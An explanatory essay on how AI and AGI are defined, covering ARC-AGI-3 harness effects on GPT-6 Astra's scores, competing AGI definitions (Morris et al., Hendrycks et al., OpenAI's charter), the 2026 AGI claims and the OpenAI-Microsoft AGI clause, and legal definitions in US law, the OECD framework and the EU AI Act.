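ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with simple video games that have no instructions. The player has to explore, guess the aim and plan. The organisers tested about 500 people and, for each level, used the median number of actions among those who finished it as a baseline. A model's score depends on how its number of actions compares with this baseline, so unnecessary actions lower its score. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that, earlier in 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent and Claude Opus 4.7 scored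 0.18 per cent. Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent in July.

Counting actions applies only part of Chollet's definition, because it measures a player's experience within the game but not the vast amount of text and practice used to train the model. A complete comparison would also have to count what people bring to the game from life experience and evolution, and nobody knows how to do that. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the concern that the tests may measure an aptitude for one kind of abstract puzzle rather than general intelligence.

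### One model, two scores

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, launched in September 2026, has two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model, and the two together form an AI system. The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the history when it gets long. ARC Prize ran both at several settings for how much the model reasons.

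| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness that keeps reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, come from different effort settings. When both harnesses use the same setting, the gap is 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort.

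OpenAI had found the likely cause in July while testing an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out the game again at each move. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI stood to benefit from this result, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra also support it.

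The gap shows that ARC-AGI-3 measures the model and harness together. Astra's parameters were the same in both harnesses, so a score that depended only on the model could not have changed this much. Legg and Hutter's definition supports the same conclusion. They define an agent as a function from everything that has happened so far to the next action, so a harness that deletes part of the history produces a different agent. Under Chollet's definition, a system that forgets what it has just worked out learns less efficiently from its experience.

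The model still matters a great deal. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* has an overstated title, since neither harness can play a game without a model. Sol's score only tripled when its reasoning was kept, and Astra did far better than Sol with the same kind of help. But the article is right to complain about selective reporting, because OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives only the 99.9 per cent figure.

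The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies under equal conditions, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to succeed with it. The harness that preserves a model's reasoning between moves is closer to the products people use and allows a fairer comparison with the human players, who also kept their train of thought between moves. In that harness, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize called this a major milestone but did not claim that Astra was AGI.

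Chollet's definition also helps decide which harnesses are acceptable. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses that developers build for the test or that contain knowledge of its format, but allows general settings available to every customer. A harness written for the games would add its programmers' knowledge, so the score would include skill that the system had not acquired itself.

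ARC Prize also tried Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code. For a maze game with guards and patrols, Astra built separate programs for finding routes, fighting and predicting the patrols' movements. The human players had no such tools, so ARC Prize attributes these results to the model and its tools together. The 62.7 per cent should likewise be attributed to the model and its harness together, because a harness that discards a model's reasoning is still part of the system being tested.

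## What separates a narrow system from a general one?

A narrow AI system does one task or a small family of related tasks, while a general one can handle a wide range, including tasks nobody prepared it for. The Dartmouth organisers didn't need the distinction in 1955, because they wanted machines to simulate every feature of intelligence. But the programs that worked in the following decades each did one thing, such as playing draughts or proving theorems. Even Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver could work only on problems that someone had first described as states and operations.

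By about 2000, people used "AI" for chess programs, spam filters and the voice guides in shopping centres, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese article on why people still hesitate to call GPT-6 "AGI". Researchers who wanted to build a machine with broad abilities could no longer explain their aim by saying they worked on AI.

### Range and minds

Searle's "strong AI" is a claim about whether a computer has a mind, not about how many tasks it can do, though writers often use the term for general systems and "weak AI" for narrow ones. A machine that understood chess but could do nothing else would support strong AI and still be narrow. If a general system did every office job without understanding any of them, Searle could consistently deny that it had a mind.

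In the Chinese room argument, Searle granted the room's ability and denied only its understanding. Readers who confuse ability with understanding can mistake this for an argument that general systems are impossible. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) leaves consciousness out of its definition of general AI because scientists have no agreed way to test a machine for it.

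### Where the name came from

Mark Gubrud, a physicist, used "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security, but hardly anyone noticed. He meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can reason with general knowledge, and that could be used wherever industry or the military would otherwise need human intelligence.

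A few years later, Ben Goertzel and other researchers were looking for a title for a book about machines with broad abilities. Huxiu reports that they rejected "Real AI" before Shane Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence", and that the group, which included Pei Wang, settled on it in 2002. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026), which Legg co-wrote, dates his suggestion to 2001. Legg hadn't heard of Gubrud's paper. Around 2005 Gubrud, whom the group didn't know, joined one of its online discussions and correctly said that he had used the term in 1997.

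The book, published in 2007, described AGI as systems with a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control that could solve varied problems and learn to solve ones "they didn't know about at the time of their creation". This definition concerns how a system learns and doesn't require it to match people at anything. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Goertzel calls the human level "an arbitrary point". He and Legg also popularised a simpler description of AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can. Morris and colleagues object that this doesn't specify which tasks or which people. Later definitions differ mainly in how they specify them.

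### Work that people pay for

In OpenAI's 2018 charter, AGI means "highly autonomous systems" that do better than people at "most economically valuable work". This definition sets the standard above human performance and requires autonomy, which the 2002 group had wanted but many later definitions omit. Morris and colleagues approve of its focus on what a system can do rather than how it works, but they doubt that economic value covers everything people mean by intelligence.

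Rebecca Johnson, a specialist in AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, raises a deeper problem in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). What counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. It can also depend on the machines. Suppose all paid work is worth 100 units and machines outperform people at work worth 60, so they qualify because that is most of the total. Competition then cuts the price of the automated work from 60 units to 10, while the other 40 units keep their price. The machines now outperform people at only 10 units out of 50, or 20 per cent, and no longer qualify, although they are as capable as before. Fixing the list of tasks and their values in a particular year would solve this, but the charter fixes neither.

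The charter also doesn't specify whether physical work such as plumbing and nursing counts. If it does, software without a body is much further from meeting the definition. Because OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021, Morris and colleagues suspect that it didn't intend to include physical work.

OpenAI's second definition of AGI, in *Our vision for the future of AGI*, is "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which doesn't mention work or autonomy. Johnson asks which humans the systems must be smarter than, at what, and with which tools.

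### A grid of performance and range

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind rate systems on performance, which is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality, which is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. The grid below gives their examples, and the last column describes the situation in September 2023.

| Performance | Narrow: a clearly defined task or set of tasks | General: a wide range of non-physical tasks |
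|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | Calculators, compilers | Services in which people do the work, such as Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1. Emerging: equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT and its rivals |
| 2. Competent: 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, detectors of abusive comments | None yet |
| 3. Expert: 90th percentile | Image generators such as DALL-E 2 | None yet |
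| 4. Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso"): 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5. Superhuman: better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and the chess engine Stockfish | None yet (this cell is "artificial superintelligence") |

A system in the general column must be able to learn new skills as well as use existing ones. Above the Emerging level, testers compare a system only with people who have the relevant skill, so they would judge its English prose against that of adults fluent in English.

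A system's rating is the minimum standard it reaches on most tasks. If testers choose ten tasks and take "most" to mean six, the system's sixth-best result sets its level. A system that beats 95 per cent of skilled adults at five tasks but only 30 per cent at the other five is Emerging. One that matches the average skilled adult at all ten is Competent, although many employers would prefer the first. This is why Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT as Emerging while granting that it was already Competent at short essays and simple programming. They recommend that developers publish a system's levels on different tasks as well as its overall level.

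Among the six test cases, the spam filter resembles the detectors of abusive comments, and a hand-coded chess program could be anywhere from Emerging to Exceptional, depending on its strength. The thermostat and the spreadsheet probably belong with the calculator at Level 0, "No AI". But that level doesn't fit the scale, because a calculator is better at arithmetic than any human and would be Superhuman if judged by performance alone. To put it at Level 0, Morris and colleagues need a definition of AI from outside the scale.

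The grid proposed by Morris and colleagues has six levels of performance but only two of generality. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised it for treating generality as binary, and proposed five levels based on how many tasks an agent masters and how varied they are. The criticism is fair, since Morris and colleagues define generality as breadth, which comes in degrees.

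### Ten abilities at ten per cent each

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI whose "cognitive versatility and proficiency" match or exceed those of a well-educated adult. They take their list of tasks from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built by analysing which test scores tend to rise and fall together. They score an AI on ten broad abilities from the theory, each worth 10 per cent of the total, and a score of 100 per cent means AGI.

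| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about unfamiliar problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
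| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Several later models are much more capable than GPT-5, but these scores still help explain the definition. A model earns full marks in mathematics by reaching the level of an educated adult, so one that proves new theorems still gets no more than 10 per cent for mathematics. The tested models scored zero for storing memories because they could not retain what they had learned after a conversation ended.

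The ten abilities come from a theory older than the dispute about AGI, so a company can't drop the ones its model fails. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* counts this as a strength, but criticizes the definition for not stating whether a system that only responds to requests can qualify. A chatbot could presumably score 100 per cent without starting any task on its own, which would make it AGI under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition but not under OpenAI's charter.

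The equal weights are harder to defend. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that can't retain anything new between sessions is generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a system could score 90 per cent and still have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores. They also compare a mind to an engine whose power depends on its weakest part, which counts against adding the scores up. Multiplying the scores instead would give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a total of zero.

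Burnell and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, also list ten abilities, including attention, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own thinking), but they don't combine the scores into a total. For each ability, they propose testing the system and a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, then reporting the percentage of people the system outperforms. They don't specify which profile of scores would count as AGI.

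The two teams disagree about tools. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including any tools its developers built in. Hendrycks and colleagues think some tools hide a missing ability, such as a web search that makes up for unreliable recall, and call these "capability contortions". People also write things down and look things up, so it seems too strict to give a system no credit for doing the same. But a company deciding whether to leave a system alone on a job for weeks needs to know whether it learns from the work or only rereads its notes.

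### One model, four verdicts

In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas, of Google, and Peter Norvig, the textbook author, argued that the best language models were already AGI because they could discuss almost any subject and do tasks that nobody had specifically trained them for. Whether GPT-4, one of their examples, counts as AGI depends on the definition.

| Definition | What it measures | GPT-4 in 2023 |
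|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Range of subjects and tasks | AGI |
| Morris and colleagues | Standard reached on most cognitive tasks | "Emerging AGI", the lowest of five levels |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten abilities of an educated adult | 27 per cent of the way |
| OpenAI's charter | Autonomous performance of paid work | Not AGI |

These writers could agree on every GPT-4 test result and still give these answers. Morris and colleagues think a general system must also perform reliably, and they are right about ordinary usage, since nobody would call a person a general expert just for being willing to attempt any question.

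### The dispute of September 2026

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and that people might later date the creation of AGI to about this time and perhaps to this model. He was less definite in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, where he called AGI "this blurry thing" and said that the model to cross most people's threshold might be Astra, its predecessor or its successor. He also considered it a detail whether a system remembers by changing its parameters or by writing notes, so he would presumably agree with Burnell and colleagues about tools.

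Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived" but did not define AGI. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that Nvidia had supplied the chips for training Astra and had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. This financial interest doesn't make his claim false. However, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he had already announced AGI in March. If he was right then, Astra can't be the model that brought it into existence.

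OpenAI's own launch posts did not use the term AGI. Huxiu reports that about a week earlier Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said the company had not quite reached AGI but would have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year, while Mark Chen, its chief research officer, put progress at 80 per cent. Altman has also called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

On 10 September the AGI Society, which represents researchers in the field, published a comparison of Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed. The society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) concludes that there is "no generally accepted empirical test for AGI". The proposed tests include Turing's game, a test in which a robot makes coffee in a stranger's kitchen, and Nilsson's employment test of whether a machine can do the jobs people do. The society could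 cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's game, and nobody had tried Astra on some of the other tests.

Astra's published scores were also uneven, ranging from 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of a mathematics benchmark to 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench. The society added a warning about which system should get credit for OpenAI's newly announced solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A stronger internal model had found the proof, and Astra had only formalised and checked it.

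Several experts rejected the claim. Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, offered to eat his hat if nobody could find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at". Such failures would count against Astra as a match for the human mind, but they would not matter under OpenAI's charter, since a system could fail a child's puzzle and still outperform people at most paid work. Joscha Bach, an early member of the AGI community, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet. Like Chollet, he was judging intelligence by how efficiently a system learns. Goertzel found that Astra did only what he could do himself, though faster, and thought it lacked a creative spark.

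Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises claims about AI, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus co-wrote the ten-ability definition, but here he used a different standard, a list of ten difficult tasks he had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. They would treat success at eight as strong evidence of generality. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses him of moving the goalposts, because several of the ten look more like superintelligence. The accusation has some force, but it doesn't support Huang's claim, because Huang had set no standard at all.

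The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has argued that a target like AGI becomes vaguer as it gets closer. Every definition of AGI excludes a chess program from the 1990s, but a more advanced system may meet some and fail others, so whether it counts as AGI depends on differences between the definitions that once seemed minor.

The same thing happens within a single measure. Huxiu reports that GPT-6 can work independently on tasks of 12 hours if it has to succeed half the time, but only 70 minutes if it has to succeed four times in five. Two people who agreed that AGI means doing a day's work unaided could therefore still disagree about whether GPT-6 qualifies, because they required different success rates.

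### A definition with money attached

For almost seven years, OpenAI had a commercial reason to care how AGI was defined. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", and Microsoft's commercial rights were to end once AGI arrived. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, observes that such a contract needs a more concrete definition than the charter's.

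In December 2024, The Information reported that under a 2023 agreement with Microsoft, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. This definition is far easier to apply than the others, but it measures commercial success. Hendrycks and colleagues object that the iPhone also earns billions without being generally intelligent. A narrow system might qualify by designing one very profitable drug, and fierce competition might keep a general system's profits too low to qualify.

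OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration. The companies changed the procedure in October 2025. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration it made. The agreement tied some of the terms to the panel's verdict, but not all of them:

- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
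- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.
- Microsoft's rights to models and products would last until 2032 either way, and would include models built after AGI.

Microsoft's Azure would also remain the only cloud service offering OpenAI's models to software developers until AGI. The announcement described who would judge whether AGI had been reached, but not what definition they would use. A panel removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but independent experts were no closer than anyone else to agreeing on a definition.

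In February 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. Two months later they dropped both. Under the terms Microsoft (2026) published on 27 April, its licence runs through 2032 and is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's payments continue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison reads that phrase as the end of the AGI clause, and it is hard to see another meaning. The agreement now relies on two dates instead of a concept that is hard to define. OpenAI published new principles at about the same time, and according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) they put less emphasis on AGI than the charter had.

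In September, a reporter asked Brockman whether he was formally declaring AGI. According to Huxiu, he replied that the term was no longer tied to the agreement with Microsoft and had become more of a concept for the company's mission. Before April, a formal declaration would have called in the panel and put years of payments in doubt. Brockman could be vague because a declaration no longer had any contractual effect.

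### Is a chatbot still narrow?

The word "narrow" no longer usefully describes a chatbot. Calling a chatbot narrow because developers train its language model mainly to predict the next fragment of text confuses the training task with the range of tasks the system can do afterwards. A chess program that became very good at chess would still only play chess, but Agüera y Arcas argues that text prediction is a special case, because predicting text well requires knowledge of whatever the text is about.

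Hendrycks and colleagues said that the chatbot models of 2025 were still narrower overall than educated adults, though "far smarter on some specific tasks". Tools widen the range of tasks a model can handle without changing the model, so generality has to be a property of the whole system. Burnell and colleagues accept the awkward consequence that a model seems to become more intelligent when someone builds better software around it.

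The distinction is therefore a scale, with the thermostat near one end. But the scale has no natural unit, because people can count tasks in different ways. A program that translates between any two of 100 languages does one task, translation, or 9,900 tasks if each direction between each pair counts as one. The spreadsheet's regression does only one task, but can do it with house prices, crop yields or any other data in two columns. Legg and Hutter had a similar difficulty, because their ranking of agents depended on the choice of programming language.

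Anyone who wants to separate narrow systems from general ones has to choose a list of tasks, a standard for each and a group of people for comparison. *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) argues that the field should give up AGI as its overall goal. Researchers would lose little by doing so, because they can aim for particular abilities, such as a system's retaining what it learned last week, and test for them.

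## How do laws define an AI system?

Most legal definitions of AI come from the textbooks. In 2018 the US Congress put two of Russell and Norvig's ideas, acting like a human and acting rationally, into a defence law. A year later the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which sets policy standards for a group of mostly rich countries, based its definition of an "AI system" on the textbooks' definition of an agent. The European Union and many other legislators then adapted the OECD's wording.

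Most legal definitions of AI left out the performance measure, the standard by which Russell and Norvig judge whether an agent is rational. This makes sense, because regulators have at least as much reason to inspect a system that makes bad decisions as one that makes good ones. But without such a standard, almost any program can count as an agent, so legislators had to find another way to separate AI from ordinary software.

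### The textbook table in a defence law

The John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2019, which became law in August 2018, contains the first statutory definition of AI at the federal level, according to Adams, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Technologies of our Time*, a handbook of commentaries on legal definitions. Section 238(g) of the act gives five descriptions, and a system needs to fit only one:

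1. It works "under varying and unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight", or it learns from data.
2. It solves tasks that need human-like abilities, such as perception, planning or communication.
3. Its makers designed it "to think or act like a human".
4. It is a set of techniques, such as machine learning, for approximating "a cognitive task".
5. Its makers designed it "to act rationally", as with a software agent or robot that achieves goals.

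The third and fifth descriptions cover three of the four groups in Russell and Norvig's table. No description covers the remaining group, thinking rationally, though the fourth comes close. Dalton's *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act* traces the fifth description to Russell and Norvig's rational agent.

The drafters also had a more recent model, the FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act, a bill introduced in 2017. *Everything Is Not Terminator* quotes its definition, which listed thinking like humans separately from acting like humans, with passing the Turing test as an example of acting like humans. Under the definition, the more human-like a system was at its tasks, the more it used AI. Congress dropped both the Turing test and this sliding scale in 2018. The Turing test would have been a poor legal standard, since the same model can pass or fail depending on its persona,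 but nothing else on the list could have been administered as a test.

The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2018) considered "acting like a human" as a legal test and found that a calculator would meet it, because a calculator does sums as people do. Section 238(g) partly avoids this result by referring to what a system's makers designed it to do, since nobody designs a calculator to act like a human. The section's first description has no such limit, so on a literal reading a thermostat is artificial intelligence under US defence law, because it operates through months of unpredictable weather without human oversight.

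That matters less than it might seem, because the definition mainly determines which projects a senior defence official coordinates and which spending counts as AI, and officials are unlikely to include thermostats in either. Dalton is more concerned that the law sets no thresholds, for example for how much human oversight is "significant".

In June 2026, Congressman Harrigan's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan, 2026) proposed keeping the five descriptions and adding a definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). An AGI would have to "match or exceed human expert performance across a wide variety of domains", including cyber offence, persuasion and self-improvement. The amendment would set no such performance requirement for AI in general.

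### Sensors, operational logic and actuators

The expert group that prepared the OECD principles published its description of an AI system in 2019. Sun and colleagues compared the group's diagram with Russell and Norvig's and found the two very similar. In the group's version, sensors collect data from the environment, an "operational logic" turns the data into predictions, recommendations or decisions, and actuators use these to change the environment. In a self-driving car, for example, the radar is a sensor and the engine is an actuator. The operational logic is nearly identical to Russell and Norvig's agent function, which maps everything an agent has perceived to an action.

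This picture fits a car better than a program that calculates credit scores. The bank's staff approve or refuse the loan, so the program has no actuator and, on a strict reading, is not an AI system. The group avoided this result by allowing people to serve as sensors and actuators, but then the AI system includes the loan officer. Sun and colleagues also point out that the three parts, unlike the textbook's scheme, don't include a computer to run the logic.

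Under the definition that OECD governments adopted in May 2019, an AI system is "machine-based", has some level of autonomy, pursues "human-defined objectives" and makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". The definition doesn't mention sensors or actuators. The word "influencing" lets it cover a credit score, which can influence a bank's decision without carrying it out.

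The European Commission's expert group published a definition in the same year. It describes AI systems as perceiving their environment, interpreting the data, reasoning about it and deciding "the best action(s) to take to achieve the given goal". "Interpret" is also the middle step in the popular formula "sense, interpret and act". The group kept a standard of rationality in the word "best", which would have caused problems in a statute. Read literally, the definition would exclude a system that regularly chose the second-best treatment for patients, so the rules would not apply to its maker.

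### The American version of 2020

Congress copied the OECD's 2019 definition almost word for word into the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 and added three steps based on the expert group's paper. The steps, as given in the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2024), are that AI systems perceive environments, abstract those perceptions into models, and use "model inference to formulate options for information or action".

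Congress also made a small change that affects older kinds of AI. The OECD's experts allowed for models built "manually or automatically", but the US law refers only to analysis "in an automated manner". If the three steps are requirements rather than a description of typical systems, the hand-coded chess program may not qualify, because its programmers worked out how to represent the game. The spreadsheet's regression fits better, because it receives data, automatically turns it into a line, and uses the line to predict a price. The act's definition of machine learning also supports including the regression, since it treats learning from data "without being explicitly programmed" as an application of AI.

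Nathan Walker, a contributor to the handbook by Adams and colleagues, praises the 2020 act for removing the comparisons with humans, although the word "perceive" is still borrowed from people and animals. He mainly complains that the definition predates ChatGPT and doesn't mention generating content. He accepts that it can still cover language models, because they generate text by making predictions. Presidents Biden and Trump used the definition in six executive orders between 2023 and 2025.

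Biden's order of October 2023 also defined an "AI system" as any software, hardware or tool "that operates in whole or in part using AI". The statute had already defined AI itself as a machine-based system, so the order's term included products that used such a system for only some of their functions. A whole car could qualify because of its parking assistant. Trump revoked the order in 2025, but the statutory definition remains.

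### What the OECD changed in 2023

OECD countries approved a new definition in November 2023. The OECD published its reasons for each change and said it wanted to align its wording with rules under discussion in the EU and Japan.

| 2019 wording | 2023 wording | OECD's reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Human-defined" objectives | "Explicit or implicit" objectives | A system can acquire objectives that nobody programmed |
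| The system makes predictions and other outputs | It "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | Input, including rules and data, plays an important role |
| Predictions, recommendations or decisions | The same, plus "content" | Generative AI is clearly covered |
| "Real or virtual" environments | "Physical or virtual" environments | Virtual environments are real too |
| Systems operate with "varying levels of autonomy" | Different systems vary in autonomy and in "adaptiveness after deployment" | Some systems keep learning in use, and the old wording could suggest that one system's autonomy changes over time |

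The OECD gives the example of a self-driving car programmed to obey traffic rules. Its implicit objective is to protect lives, although the car doesn't "know" this. ChatGPT acquired its objectives partly by imitating human writing and partly from people's feedback during training.

Margaret Mitchell, an AI researcher who also contributed to the handbook, finds the word "implicit" confusing. She suggests it might refer to the smaller goals a system sets itself, such as getting out the bread when someone asks for a sandwich. She also objects that the new wording removes the people who build AI from the definition. Her first complaint is fair, since her example and the OECD's describe different things. Her second is less persuasive, because legislators can place duties on developers without mentioning them in the definition. Under the old wording, a company could also argue that the law didn't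 apply to its chatbot because nobody had defined the objective it was pursuing.

The most important addition was "infers". Mitchell argues that the word suggests a thinking mind, and that the definition excludes rule-based programs and Deep Blue because they don't infer in the everyday or the technical sense. She also argues that it wrongly includes traditional weather forecasts, which a computer calculates from measurements and the equations of physics. It is hard to accept both examples, because if calculating a forecast with fixed equations counts as inference, calculating a chess move with fixed rules should too.

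The OECD's explanation supports including both. It says a system infers when it "computes an output by processing the input through one or more models". That depends on what a model is, and the OECD's use of the word has changed. In 2019 a model was a representation of the environment, such as a self-driving car's estimate of where other vehicles are. Sun and colleagues found several meanings of "model" in the explanatory memorandum that followed the revision (OECD, 2024), including any function that turns inputs into outputs. Under that meaning, nearly every program infers. The OECD's recommendation is not binding, and the memorandum deliberately leaves questions of liability to governments, so the vagueness does little harm there. It becomes more of a problem when a binding law adopts the term.

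### How the EU replaced a list with a verb

The EU's AI Act began with a different approach. In the Commission's draft of April 2021, an AI system was software that produced outputs for human-defined objectives and that someone had developed with a technique on an attached list. The list had three groups:

- machine learning, including deep learning;
- logic- and knowledge-based approaches, including expert systems;
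- statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimization methods.

A list is easy to apply because a developer knows which techniques went into a product. But this one covered a great deal of ordinary software. The spreadsheet would have counted as AI because its regression is a statistical approach, and the chess program because it uses search. The spam filter and the two language-model systems would have counted too. Only the thermostat would clearly have fallen outside the list. A list also goes out of date, so the draft gave the Commission power to amend it.

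The member states' governments removed the third group in their December 2022 version and required that a system "infers" how to achieve its objectives. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed dropping the whole list and referred to "explicit or implicit objectives", five months before the OECD approved that phrase. Sun and colleagues write that the OECD and the EU influenced each other. The OECD revised its definition with the draft AI Act in mind, and the EU then brought its final text closer to the OECD's.

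The final Act entered into force in August 2024. Article 3(1) uses nearly the same words as the OECD's revision, defining an AI system as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". Recital 12, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, keeps part of the old list. It names machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches as techniques that enable inference, but omits statistics and optimization.

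The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, took effect in July 2026. The Commission's original proposal, from November 2025, focused on deadlines and duties and did not change the wording of the definition in Article 3(1).

### Seven elements

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divides the definition in Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act into seven elements. The Commission released the guidelines in February 2025 and formally adopted them in July.

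| Element | Commission's reading | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-based | Runs on hardware and software, including quantum and even biological computers | Devices that don't compute |
| Autonomy | Has some independence from human control | Tools that people operate entirely by hand |
| Adaptiveness | May keep learning in use | Nothing, because "may" makes it optional |
| Objectives | Has goals that developers stated or that observers can deduce from its behaviour | Very little |
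| Inference | Uses AI techniques to work out how to produce outputs | Most ordinary software |
| Outputs | Produces predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | Very little |
| Influence | Affects physical objects or digital spaces | Very little |

The autonomy requirement is easy to meet. A program that waits for someone to type in data still meets it if it produces an output that nobody specified exactly, as a spreadsheet does whenever it calculates a prediction.

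The Commission distinguishes a system's objectives from its intended purpose. A company's virtual assistant may have the objective of accurately answering questions about a set of documents, and the intended purpose of helping one department with its work. Whether an output is a recommendation or a decision can depend on how people use it. Software that ranks job applicants makes recommendations if a manager reads the ranking, but decisions if the company applies the results automatically.

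A system doesn't need to show all seven elements at once. The Commission separates a system's development phase from its use phase, and an element may appear in only one of them. A spam filter that learned from labelled messages before its release therefore still counts as an AI system after its developers freeze its parameters. Under Kenton and colleagues' causal test, by contrast, freezing a learned controller generally stopped it from being an agent.

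The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission also warns against applying the definition mechanically. Even so, European companies have more official guidance than American ones are likely to get. According to the handbook, a 2024 Supreme Court decision weakened US agencies' authority to interpret statutes, which puts more pressure on Congress to write clear definitions.

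### What "infers" requires

The other elements exclude so little that "infers" is the main element that distinguishes AI from other software. The Commission calls inference an "indispensable condition" and gives it two meanings. It can mean obtaining an output from an input while the system is in use, or deriving a model or an algorithm from data or encoded knowledge while the system is being built.

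The Commission puts more weight on the second meaning because Article 3(1) refers to inferring "how to" generate outputs. A calculator gets from 2 + 3 to 5 without working out how to add, whereas a spam filter works out how to sort messages, because nobody specifies which words indicate junk. This reading makes the EU's definition considerably narrower than the OECD's, although both use the verb "infer".

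The distinction is clear for machine learning but much less clear for hand-written programs. Recital 12 excludes systems that follow rules "defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". Yet the Commission counts early medical expert systems as AI, and their rules came entirely from human experts. The best way to reconcile the two is to look at what the program does with the rules. Suppose doctors enter one rule linking certain symptoms to an infection and another linking that infection to a treatment. An expert system can combine the rules to recommend the treatment for those symptoms, even though nobody wrote a rule linking them directly. A payroll program, by contrast, only carries out steps in the order its programmer chose.

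### The systems left out

The guidelines describe four groups of systems that fall outside the definition, even though the Commission accepts that some of them can infer "in a narrow manner".

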